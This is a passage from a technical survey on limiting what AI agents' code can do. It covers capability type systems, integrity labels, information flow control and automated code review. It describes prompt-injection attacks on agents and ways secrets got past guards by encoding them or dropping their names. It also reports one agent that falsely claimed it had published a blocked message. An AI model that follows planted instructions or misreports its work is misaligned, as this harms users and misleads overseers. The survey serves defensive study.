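Here $e$ is any code that uses only the variables listed in $\Gamma$, and $\gamma$ assigns those variables values, all of which must be acceptable. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the chosen definition of acceptable effects, and $\rho$ for the basic capabilities, such as the printer, that the code may hold directly. The right-hand side is the set of programs whose effects and results are acceptable. The proof covers each way of building a program in the language and does not depend on what $e$ is for or who wrote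 it.

The definition of "acceptable" can't be arbitrary. It has to meet three conditions:

- Having no effects and returning any acceptable value must be acceptable.
- If two steps are acceptable separately, doing one after the other must be too.
- Any use of the basic capabilities in $\rho$ must be acceptable.

For the sales report, the developer could define acceptable effects as getting sales from the query object and writing to the output file. The developer would have to prove that the query object only reads. The theorem would then cover any report function the agent might write. It could not guarantee a correct total, because nobody can force unknown code to return a particular value.

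Devriese and colleagues extend the theorem to a core version of JavaScript with changeable memory, which requires considerably more mathematics. They also show that ambient authority weakens the theorem. If any program can use the printer just by naming it, the upper-case function no longer restricts anything, and the theorem applies only if all printing counts as acceptable. The theorem can still bound what code does on the network, provided the network isn't also available to every program.

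### TACIT: checking an agent's programs before they run

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the programs that an agent runs as part of its work. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent submits short programs in a restricted form of Scala 3 instead of calling its tools one at a time, and the compiler checks each program before it runs.

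Scala's experimental capture checking records capabilities in types. A function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where the braces list the capabilities it may use. A function that lists no capabilities is pure, meaning it has no side effects. To work with files, the agent's program requests a capability for one folder and uses it inside a block of code. The type rules prevent the block from returning anything that still holds the capability. The restricted form of Scala also bans features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions and looking up program parts by name at run time.

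TACIT protects secrets by giving programs the text of files in protected folders inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` operation applies a function to the text and wraps the result, but it accepts only pure functions. A program can therefore count the clauses in a secret contract, but it won't compile if it also tries to copy the text to another file. If the program prints a wrapped value, the agent gets a row of asterisks, while the user's screen shows the text. For work such as summarising, the program can send the text to a trusted local model, whose answer is also wrapped.

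Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 cases where the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to have permission. They ran these 131 trials on each of two models, with and without the wrapper. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

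| Model | Secure with wrapper | Secure without | Tasks done with wrapper | Tasks done without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The perfect scores are expected if the compiler and the library work correctly, so the trials mostly test for mistakes in building them. Without the wrapper, much depends on the model. Claude resisted all 120 injections but leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 other cases, while MiniMax leaked them in 3 of the 120 and 8 of the 11.

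Writing Scala did not make the agents much worse at their tasks. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, where an agent fixes real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% of problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

In the bug-fixing test, TACIT checks the Scala program that edits the project, but not the code that this program writes into the project's files. It also does not check what an external command, such as a test suite, does once the agent's program starts it. Odersky and colleagues recommend a strict allowlist and a sandbox for such commands.

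### LACUNA: the variables in scope as permissions

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) fills gaps in a program while it runs. The developer marks a gap, describes the task in words and specifies the type of result. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code for it. The compiler checks that code as though a developer had typed it there, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt.

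The generated code can use any variable in scope at that point in the program, so with capture checking turned on, those variables are the agent's permissions. If the sales company left a gap where only the query object and the output file were in scope, the model could write any report that needed only those two. If the developer had opened the database connection a few lines earlier in the same block, the model's code could use that connection too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as tight as the scope the developer provides. They also recommend the same restricted form of Scala that TACIT uses, since ordinary Scala lets code start an outside program without holding any capability.

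The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, a model is supposed to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return a number. Its code does the subtraction but then returns text. Python would carry out the subtraction before reaching the mistake. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The attacker succeeded in 8 of 1,898 trials across two models. The figures they quote for TACIT on the same tasks add up to 1 success in 1,898 trials. They point out that the type system can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability it legitimately needs.

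LACUNA solved fewer customer service tasks than an ordinary agent, although the paper's abstract describes the results as "on par". With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks and the ordinary agent solved 90.0%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, they solved 29.1% and 33.2% respectively. In one part of the benchmark, the compiler rejected 89% of the code that Gemini wrote, so that code could neither do damage nor help customers.

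### CapScope: separate grants for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* presents CapScope, a system that adds a check to the harness and gives each agent in a team its own list of permitted actions. It doesn't change the agent's tools or programming language. Before any agent opens a project file, a separate model call, given only the user's request and the project's file names, proposes the permissions the whole task will need. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a fixed ceiling. When one agent delegates work to another, the harness grants the new agent only permissions within that ceiling.

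In the paper's main example, one agent runs the tests and another repairs the source code. Somebody has planted an instruction in the test output to replace a signing key in a source file. The testing agent may try to follow it, but has no permission to write source code. A single policy for the whole task couldn't prevent the replacement, because it would have to allow source edits for the repair.

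The experiment combined five small Python repairs, five places to plant an instruction and four kinds of policy. It ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs, all with the same model. Each planted instruction was to run a utility in the project or write to a project file, actions a developer might reasonably want in some other task.

| Policy | Injected effect occurred | Repairs completed | Mean time |
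| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangers such as reading password files, so it made almost no difference to these ordinary-looking actions. Under CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and the harness let it through in 3. The difference from the other policies is too large to be due to chance, but five small repairs can't show how well CapScope would work on a large project.

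In all three successful attacks, the planted instruction was in a project guidance file that the agent loads automatically. The paper describes two ways an attack can get through. An agent can be given more access than its job requires, such as a whole folder when it needs one file. The planted instruction can also influence how the coordinating agent describes a subtask, so that the new agent receives the permission the attacker wants.

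Two of the seven repair failures happened because the ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. Some of the extra time came from agents that kept retrying a blocked action. No person was available to intervene, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit.

Although the paper uses the vocabulary of capabilities, it calls CapScope a reference monitor, a component that checks every request against a policy before allowing it. The model still requests files and commands by name, and CapScope looks up whether that agent may use them. In an object-capability system, the agent could not even refer to a file unless it had been given a capability for it. CapScope does resolve links before checking a path, which prevents one common mismatch between the path it checks and the file that path leads to.

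The difference matters most for commands. Suppose the testing agent may run `pytest`, a common Python testing tool. CapScope checks that the command is on the agent's list, but it doesn't check what the project code imported by `pytest` does. If one agent may only write source files and another may only run tests, the first agent's code can still run when the second runs the tests, so the design still needs a process sandbox.

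### What a grant leaves open

A bound based on capabilities covers what code could do with its references, which may be much more than it does. Gordon (2020), in *Designing with Static Capabilities and Effects*, compares this gap to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. In one example, a version of C# runs two pieces of code at the same time only if neither receives a reference it could use to change shared data. The rule rejects code that copies such a reference from one variable to another but never changes anything. An effect system, which works out what code does by analysing its contents, could accept this code.

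Gordon regards ignoring the contents as a trade-off that makes the analysis simpler but less precise. For the sales company, the imprecision is probably worth accepting because the agent may rewrite the report every month. Each rewrite would require a new analysis of the contents, but a bound based on the two references would still hold.

Libraries are a bigger practical problem. A report might use a library that produces spreadsheets and might also open files by itself. TACIT's compiler lets restricted code use a library that passes the same checks, or one that a programmer has marked as safe. The programmer is responsible for that claim, and a mistake affects every program that uses the library. Most existing libraries are written to open whatever they need by name, so somebody would have to adapt or vouch for them.

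Much of the code that agents write is in Python, where any function can open a file by its path, whatever arguments it receives. Zhao and colleagues say their guarantees don't apply to the Python software behind most agent frameworks. If the sales report is in Python, passing it a query object makes the program tidier but doesn't limit what the report's code can do.

The company could still get a similar bound from the operating system. On FreeBSD, the main program could open the output file and a channel to a helper that answers monthly sales queries, then run the agent's code in a separate process in capability mode. The kernel would stop that process from opening anything else by name, whatever language the code was in. Python finds its libraries by path, so the process has to load them before it enters capability mode. It must not load the agent's file until afterwards, because importing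 a Python file runs the code in it.

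## Can a system track who wrote the code and what data it has read?

The two references passed to the report function protect the sales records only when the company's own main program loads the function. Information flow control instead ties the restriction to the file containing the agent's code. Files and processes carry labels, and fixed rules determine how a label spreads when one of them affects another, so the agent's code stays labeled no matter who runs it. Similar labels can track a secret after a program has read it.

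### Labels that follow information

Ordinary access control decides whether a program may open a file, but doesn't follow the contents afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every file, variable and user a security class, which works as a label. A flow relation, written $\rightarrow$, lists the classes between which information may move. An operation written $\oplus$ gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from $a_1$ to $a_n$ and stores it in $b$, the flow is secure only if

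$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \dots \oplus \underline{a_n} \rightarrow \underline{b}$$

where an underlined letter stands for the object's class.

Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a subset of these three categories, and data combined from two classes takes every category in either. A summary of medical and financial records therefore belongs to {medical, financial}, and a program may store it only in a file whose class includes both. The classes form a lattice, which here means that any two have a lowest class into which data from both may flow.

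The flow relation is transitive, so if each step in a program is secure, the whole sequence is too. A checker can therefore examine one operation at a time, without the search through future states that made the general question about access rights undecidable.

Information can also move without anyone copying it. Suppose $b$ starts out nonzero, and a program sets it to zero only if $a$ is zero. Anyone who later looks at $b$ learns whether $a$ was zero, even if the program never changed $b$. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The sales company would have one if the agent wrote a settings file containing "clean up: yes" and the nightly job deleted rows whenever it found that line. The agent would have changed what was in the database without any of its text entering it.

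A system can catch implicit flows by assigning a class to each process as well as each file. It lets a process read a file only if the file's class may flow to the process's class, and write a file only if the process's class may flow to the file's. The process then can't carry information anywhere forbidden, whatever it does internally.

### Biba's rules for trust

Denning's examples are about secrets, but the sales company lost data to code that nobody should have trusted with it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for a US Air Force project, labels each file and process with an integrity level to prevent this kind of damage. A file's level depends on how much harm sabotaging it could do, and a process's level depends partly on how much its user is trusted.

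Biba separates direct threats, such as a program overwriting another program's data, from indirect threats, such as a program supplying a faulty subroutine for another program to run. Biba compares the first to an assault with a knife and the second to poison slipped into food. In one of the report's examples, a critical military logistics program calls a library routine that plans routes. If the routine is less protected from tampering than the program, someone can sabotage the program by altering the routine.

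Biba's strict integrity policy has three rules:

- A process may read only files at its own level or higher.
- It may write only files at its own level or lower.
- It may call on only those processes at its own level or lower.

Running a file counts as reading it, because a process gets its instructions by reading them. A trusted process therefore can't run less trusted code. Biba proves that information can never move to a more trusted level under these rules, since each read or write in a chain keeps it at the same level or moves it to a lower one.

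The report also describes two looser policies that let a process read anything. Under the low-water mark policy, reading a less trusted file lowers the process to that file's level. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed, and the rules prevent only writing to higher levels.

A path limit works much like the ring policy. The agent can't change trusted files outside `reports/`, but trusted programs can load whatever the agent writes in that directory. Biba accepts that under the ring policy each program must check for itself what it reads, and the nightly job doesn't.

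A program can't leak a secret it hasn't read, but it can introduce bad data even if it hasn't read any, as Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control* points out. The company would therefore have to mark the agent's process as less trusted from the start, instead of waiting for it to open a suspicious web page.

### The nightly job under three policies

Suppose the sales company uses two integrity levels. The live database and the job's main program are high, and the agent and everything it writes are low. The job starts at the high level and then tries to load the agent's code.

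| Policy | Loading the agent's code | Deleting sales records | Producing the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | Succeeds, and the job stays high | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Low-water mark | Succeeds, and the job drops to low | Fails | Succeeds, but only a low-level program can mail it |
| Strict integrity | Fails | Never attempted | Fails |

The low-water mark gives the most useful result here. After the job drops to the low level, it can still read the sales figures, because a low process may read high data, and it can add them up and write a low-level report file. The database blocks the clean-up function from deleting rows, because a low process may not change high data. The job can't call a high-level mail service either, so the company would need to run a mail program at the low level.

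The same thing happens to any process that loads the file. If a developer imports the function in a terminal, that process also drops to the low level, so it can't change the live database even if it finds the cloud credentials. The company doesn't need a complete list of the programs that might load the file, which was the hard part of calculating effects from permissions. The policy also handles the meeting notes that no program read until June. The new script would drop to the low level when it read them, even though the agent hadn't written anything since March.

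This works only if both the operating system and the database enforce the labels, and if the labels stay attached when the code is copied to the server. Git records a file's contents and a few basic settings, but not security labels. The tool that installs merged code would have to restore them, perhaps based on the account that made each commit. If the agent commits under a developer's account, that method would give the agent's code the developer's level.

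Integrity levels also don't make a program correct. If a trusted developer had written the same clean-up function, it would have run at the high level and deleted the records. Biba calls such errors internal threats and leaves them to program verification.

### Testing for influence directly

Biba's rules restrict reading and writing in order to prevent influence. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define the absence of influence itself and call it noninterference. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands by various users, and let $[\![w]\!]_u$ be what user $u$ sees after all of them have run. Let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands of a group $G$. Then $G$ doesn't interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every possible $w$ and every $u$ in $G'$,

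$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![P_G(w)]\!]_u$$

The same test works for a set of commands. In the paper's example, the set contains the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands don't interfere with a user, nothing anybody does with them changes what that user reads from the file. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that it doesn't exist.

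For the sales company, $w$ could be everything that happened in a month, including the timer's command to start the nightly job. If we remove the agent's commands and replay the rest, the job starts as before but has no clean-up function to call, so the records remain. The agent therefore interferes with everybody who reads the database, even though it never accessed the database directly. We can establish this without knowing in advance that the influence went through the nightly job.

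Complete noninterference would make the agent useless, because the managers are supposed to see a report that the agent has affected. The company would instead require that the agent not affect what readers of the database see, and would exempt the report from this rule.

Goguen and Meseguer criticise methods that trace every chain of possible flows, because analysts end up studying many cases that can't occur. Their definition avoids this, but someone must prove that a model of the whole system satisfies it, then check that the real software matches the model. SRI, where they developed the theory, says it has provided a formal basis for military security policies and ways of verifying them, but few companies would attempt such a proof for a reporting script.

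### How far influence can spread

In the sales example, one program connects the agent to the database, but influence can spread much further when programs change other programs. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. If a virus infects one of Alice's programs and Bob runs that program, the virus can use Bob's rights to infect his files. Anyone who then runs Bob's infected programs spreads it further.

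Cohen showed that a virus can spread to everyone reachable by following shared information from person to person (the transitive closure of sharing), even if no user breaks a rule. In five experiments on a Unix system, a virus planted in a new graphics program gained all system rights within an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. Cohen also built a virus for a system that enforced secrecy levels. It moved from a lower level to a higher one without exploiting any flaw, because secrecy rules allow information to move upwards.

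A virus can spread this far when people share information, they can pass on what they receive, and the system can interpret any information as a program. Cohen considers removing each of these conditions.

Without sharing, a virus stays where it started. The company could keep the agent's code inside its own virtual machine forever, but then the company would never get a report from the agent. Cohen calls this isolationism and says it is unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

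Limiting how far information may travel is less drastic. In one of Cohen's schemes, each file records how many times people have shared it or the information it came from, and the file becomes unusable once that count passes a set limit. With a limit of one, people can accept files from a colleague they trust without worrying about whom that colleague trusts. But this wouldn't have protected the sales records if the nightly job took its code directly from the agent.

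The remaining option is to stop treating data as code. A system that can only display files can't become infected, which is why the job that read product names and printed them as headings was safe. Cohen thinks such limits could work for mail systems and fixed databases but not for software development, where people need to run what they write.

Cohen also describes a "flow list", which records every user who has affected a file. Anything computed from several files gets all the names on their lists, much as Denning's medical and financial labels combine. An administrator can set conditions on the list. For example, Alice might be allowed to use a file that both Bob and Carol have affected, but not one that only one of them has affected.

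Cohen mainly objects that strict rules make a system less usable over time. Tracking information flows exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast enough in general. Practical systems therefore overestimate the flows, and every overestimate denies somebody information they should have had. Cohen argues that such a system tends towards isolation unless its estimates become exact. Biba's rules add to the problem by giving each result the trust level of its least trusted input.

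Cohen's paper also suggests that it should be possible to raise a program's integrity after testing and verifying it, just as governments declassify secrets that no longer need protection. This is called endorsement, and it makes the strict policy usable for the nightly job. The company tests a particular version of the report code and marks it as high-integrity, and the job can then load it. A flow list could enforce this by requiring a reviewer's name next to the agent's, but the name would show only that the reviewer had affected the file, not how much the review was worth.

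### Rights that depend on which code has run

Some systems apply these ideas inside a single program. The Java and Microsoft .NET runtimes, which load and run code, traditionally limited the rights of each piece of code according to its origin. Before a sensitive operation, the runtime checked the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not yet finished. It allowed the operation only if all the code on the stack had the necessary right, unless trusted code had explicitly overridden this rule.

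*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) objects that this check ignores any function that has already returned. Suppose the sales company's main program calls the agent's function to find out which rows came from trial runs. The function returns the wrong list, and the main program deletes those rows. By then, the agent's function has left the stack, so the runtime finds only trusted code there and allows the deletion.

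Their system keeps a record of current rights, $C$, for the running program. Whenever a piece of code $f$ runs, the runtime replaces $C$ with

$$C \cap S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ is the fixed set of rights assigned to $f$ when it was loaded. The agent's function has no right to delete rows, so after calling it the main program doesn't have that right either. The loss lasts after the function returns, which makes this a version of Biba's low-water mark with sets of rights instead of levels.

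Trusted code can explicitly restore rights, but only those in its own fixed set. Abadi and Fournet propose special syntax for granting rights and for accepting the results of untrusted code. A developer could check the list of rows, accept it, and then delete the rows. The program would then contain an explicit endorsement that a colleague can find.

The runtime needs to store only one set of rights and can skip updates that wouldn't change it. Abadi and Fournet built parts of the system but published no detailed speed measurements, because they thought the figures would mean little until the system was fully integrated into .NET. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann call history-based control safe but warn that it may stop authorised code from running.

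Abadi and Fournet considered full information flow control too restrictive for general-purpose runtimes, which is partly why their simpler rule tracks which code has run but not which data it has read. Trusted code that read the agent's "clean up: yes" setting would therefore keep its rights, and the deletion would go ahead.

### Labels enforced by the operating system

SELinux, a security system built into Linux, uses type enforcement. Every process has a label called a domain, every file has a type, and a central policy lists what each domain may do to each type. The system refuses anything the policy doesn't list, even if the user account's permissions would allow it. The company could give the agent's files their own type and leave that type out of the policy's list for the nightly job's domain.

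A Python job imports code by reading the file, so a rule against executing the agent's files wouldn't stop the import. The policy would have to forbid reading them. SELinux also gives a new file its folder's type by default, so the restriction again depends on where the file was written. A policy rule can instead choose the type according to the program that created the file. Type enforcement doesn't lower a process's trust level after it reads an untrusted file, so whoever writes the policy must decide in advance what each domain may read.

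Windows has integrity levels similar to Biba's. According to Microsoft's *Exploring the Windows Security Survival Guide*, they can stop a less trusted process from reading or changing more trusted objects, even when ordinary access lists would allow it. This protects trusted files from the agent's process, but the nightly job needs protection from files the agent leaves behind.

*Provenance-based integrity protection for windows* (Sze and Sekar, 2015) describes Spif, a system that tracks where code and data came from. If code or data from an untrusted source influences a process, Spif prevents that process from modifying important system resources or interacting with trusted processes. In his dissertation, Sze (2016) traces the underlying problem to operating systems that use the user as the basic unit of trust. A coding agent that runs under its developer's account is a recent example of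 this problem.

Spif works with unmodified browsers, office software and media players on Windows versions from XP to 10. Sze and Sekar report that it stopped various malware attacks, including Stuxnet, and had minimal performance overhead. These results suggest that origin tracking is practical on an ordinary computer. But Spif is designed to keep out malware, and developers want to run most of the code their agents write. The company would probably have to endorse files much more often than an office worker who occasionally downloads a program.

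### Tracking secrets inside an agent

Integrity labels wouldn't stop the report code from reading customers' details and sending them to a stranger. To prevent that, the labels have to record which secrets a process has read. The rules then work in the opposite direction from integrity rules, so a process that has read secret data may not write to a public file or send the data to an outside service.

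Language models make such tracking difficult because any word a model produces could depend on anything in its prompt. A cautious system would therefore have to label everything the agent did after opening a secret file as secret, and everything after opening a stranger's web page as untrusted. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid some of this labeling by keeping data away from the model that makes the decisions.

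In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. A separate model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The software that runs the program labels each value with its sources and who may see it, and checks those labels before each tool call. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a document to an address mentioned in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it might change the address. Because the address is labeled as coming from the notes, a policy can block the email.

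Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a fairly small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But AgentDojo's tasks mostly involve assistants using tools such as email and banking, so the result may not hold for large programming projects.

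FIDES, by researchers at Microsoft, labels data for secrecy and trust. It can store a tool's output in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the contents to another tool without reading them, so the labels on its prompt stay the same. If the model reads the contents, their labels apply to everything it does next. TACIT's `Classified` wrapper also lets a program handle text that the agent can't see.

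All these labels govern what happens while the agent is working. When the nightly job runs a program the agent saved a week earlier, the labels help only if the system stored them with the file and the job's computer enforces them.

### An approved service that received secrets

A policy that ignores the contents of a message can let a secret out through an approved channel. Singh and Srinivasa tested this in November 2026 with an agent that had to upload a status report. The agent's sandbox had no network access, but a mediator program outside it could send requests for the agent. A guard approved each request according to its destination. The attacks were instructions planted in project files or simulated tool output, including instructions to send a secret to the same service that received the report.

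The table counts an attack as harmful if a secret left the project, a protected file changed, or the agent contacted a forbidden service.

| Controls | Pilot: harmful attacks | Pilot: ordinary tasks done | Larger test: harmful attacks | Larger test: ordinary tasks done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
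| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but it also caused every ordinary task that needed an upload to fail. The mediator made those uploads work again but also let secrets through, because ordinary uploads and requests carrying secrets both went to the approved service.

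The search for secrets blocked any request that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. It looked perfect in the pilot, but in the larger test one attack got past it both times by sending the secret's value without the name that preceded it in the file. In a separate test, two attacks got past it by encoding the secret. The search compared text and did not track where it came from. A label attached when the agent read the file would have survived both changes, as long as the system treated the model's output as possibly containing the secret.

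The same problem appeared with two existing tools, the SafeAgents guard and the OpenShell sandbox. When the researchers added their own mediator, it delivered an encoded copy of the whole secret file in both runs of one attack.

They then tried approving the contents as well as the destination, using a rule that accepted only four exact versions of a public status message. The rule blocked both attacks. It also blocked both ordinary uploads, because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent still reported that it had published the message. A more flexible rule, which recognised the different ways of writing a line break, let both ordinary uploads through and still blocked both attacks.

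These tests were small and used a single model, invented secrets and attacks written by the researchers, so the counts are no basis for predicting how often secrets would leak in practice. The flexible rule also worked under easy conditions, because the one public message it should allow was known in advance, unlike the text of a monthly sales report, which changes every time.

### Labels that spread too far

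Without labels for individual values, a system may have to restrict everything a process does after it reads a secret. Singh and Srinivasa tested a rule like this, which refused all of an agent's later network requests and shell commands once it had tried to read a listed secret file. None of the six attack runs did any harm. But in the ordinary tasks, the rule also refused all five attempted uploads and all five shell commands, four of which only encoded a public file.

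This problem is often called label creep, and Biba noticed it in the low-water mark policy. A process that reads one untrusted file can lose the ability to change the files it needs for the rest of its work. Restarting it is the only way to recover. If the labels on files can fall too, careless reading may eventually bring every file and process to the lowest level.

Splitting the nightly job into two processes, as suggested earlier, would also reduce creep. Only the process that loads the agent's code would drop, and the main program would stay high. But the main program would also drop if it read the finished report, so a trusted component has to check the report first. That component could endorse the report only if it is a table with one plausible total for each product, which is much easier to check than the program that produced it.

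Labels can also fail to spread far enough. Denning leaves out Lampson's covert channels, such as slowing the machine down to send a signal. Even ordinary flows are easy to miss when labels change as a program runs. In Denning's example, $b$ and $c$ both start false. If a secret value $a$ is false, the program sets $c$ to true. Then, if $c$ is still false, it sets $b$ to true. At the end $b$ always equals $a$, but a system that updates labels only when a value changes still marks $b$ as public. Denning solves this by having the compiler add code that updates $c$'s label even when the program doesn't change $c$.

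Labels can also reveal secrets. If a file disappears from a user's view because its class has risen, its absence can serve as a signal. A program can also send a signal through a record of refused operations, by deliberately attempting forbidden operations in a pattern that encodes a secret. Such channels matter less for the accident at the sales company, because a program can't delete a database row just by slowing the computer down.

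Endorsement is likely to be the larger burden for the company. Each time the agent edits the report code, the new version is labeled low again, even if someone endorsed the old one. One endorsement a month may be manageable for the nightly job. A developer who wants to test every edit with rights over live data would need one each time, and would soon be tempted to endorse whatever the agent writes in `reports/`. The label would then depend only on the folder, so the company would again be relying on a path limit.

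## Can reviewing the code before it runs close the gap?

An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it, but a good enough check would prevent most of the problems described so far. If a reviewer notices that the clean-up function picks the wrong rows and sends it back, it hardly matters that an agent wrote it or that the nightly job is allowed to delete sales records. How well review works depends on how reliably reviewers catch mistakes and on whether the code they approve is the code that later runs.

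### Rice's theorem

No software can review code perfectly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 doctoral dissertation that, for almost any question about what programs do, no software can give the right answer for every program.

The theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, so two programs that do the same thing either both have the property or both lack it. Deleting a sales record is a property of this kind. Containing the word "delete" isn't, because it depends on how somebody wrote the program, and a text search can settle it. The property must also be non-trivial, which means that some programs have it and others don't. In symbols, let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program number $e$ computes, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of such functions. An algorithm can correctly decide for every $e$ whether

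$$\varphi_e \in \mathcal{C}$$

only if $\mathcal{C}$ is empty or contains every function that a program can compute.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose we had a perfect checker for deletions. Take any calculation $P$ that has no access to the database, and write a program $Q$ that runs $P$ and then deletes a sales record. $Q$ deletes the record exactly when $P$ stops, so we could learn whether $P$ stops by giving the checker the text of $Q$, without running it. This would work for every $P$, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

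The same construction works for other properties. Suppose a program that loops forever and does nothing lacks the property, and a program $R$ has it. If $Q$ runs $P$ and then behaves like $R$, $Q$ has the property only if $P$ stops. If the endless loop has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property, since a checker for one also checks the other. Harrison and colleagues used a similar construction to show that nobody can predict every leak of access rights.

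### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always gives an answer, is always right and works for every program. A company can do without at least one of these properties.

The company could accept a checker that rejects some safe programs. For example, the checker could reject any report code that sends the database anything except a few fixed read-only queries. It would reject $Q$ even when $P$ never stops and the deletion never happens. It would also reject a correct clean-up function, which is a drawback if the company wants one. The compiler checks in TACIT, which track the capabilities a program may use, are a more refined version of this approach.

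A developer could also prove facts about a particular program, for example that the clean-up function deletes only rows with a certain mark, and software can check each step of the proof. The theorem rules out only a method that finds the right answer for every program someone might submit.

Or the company could restrict the language. If the agent has to write reports in a language with no delete command, its programs can't delete anything, so there is no need to check them for deletion. If every loop must have a fixed limit, every program stops, so a checker can at least find out what a program does to one night's data by running it on a copy.

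Rice's theorem is therefore a weaker objection to review than it may seem. The sales company has to judge a few dozen lines of code, not every possible program. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, though checking every state of a real one would take far too long. A harder problem for the company is knowing which rows came from trial runs. Otherwise, nobody can establish, by review or by proof, that the function deletes the right ones.

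### How often automated reviewers catch wrong code

The clean-up function passed its tests, so the most relevant evidence concerns code that looks right and passes tests but is wrong. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

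Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
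| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted the patch in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%) and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). Most of the correct rejections named the defect that the stricter tests check for, so the reviewers weren't just guessing. Each review cost about four cents in model fees.

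The labels are open to dispute because the stricter tests derive from the official fix, and for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the study no longer supports its finding that high effort catches more wrong patches than low effort. Shen and colleagues also have an interest in the subject because they develop an agent harness that has a model review every push, though these results do little to promote it.

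About 17% of the Django patches that agents submitted and the benchmark passed were wrong by the study's stricter tests. Out of 100 such patches, a reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong ones would let through seven or eight wrong patches.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced known bugs in open-source Python projects back to the changes that introduced them, producing a set of 174 verified changes with one known defect each. Eight review agents, built from four models, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist then commented on the changes, and other language models judged whether any comment identified the defect. The best two agents found about 33% of the defects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged Gemini Code Assist by whether its comments seemed sensible would badly overrate it as a safeguard.

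The two best agents did better on severe defects, finding 46% and 49% of them. These agents used models from 2025, so current ones might well find more. But Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should help human reviewers rather than decide by themselves what to merge.

Review can work much better on small, self-contained programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs. Farrag estimates that for 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy, this review would produce 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. Since 93.1% of fixes for correctly rejected programs passed, the reviewers must have caught nearly all of the buggy ones.

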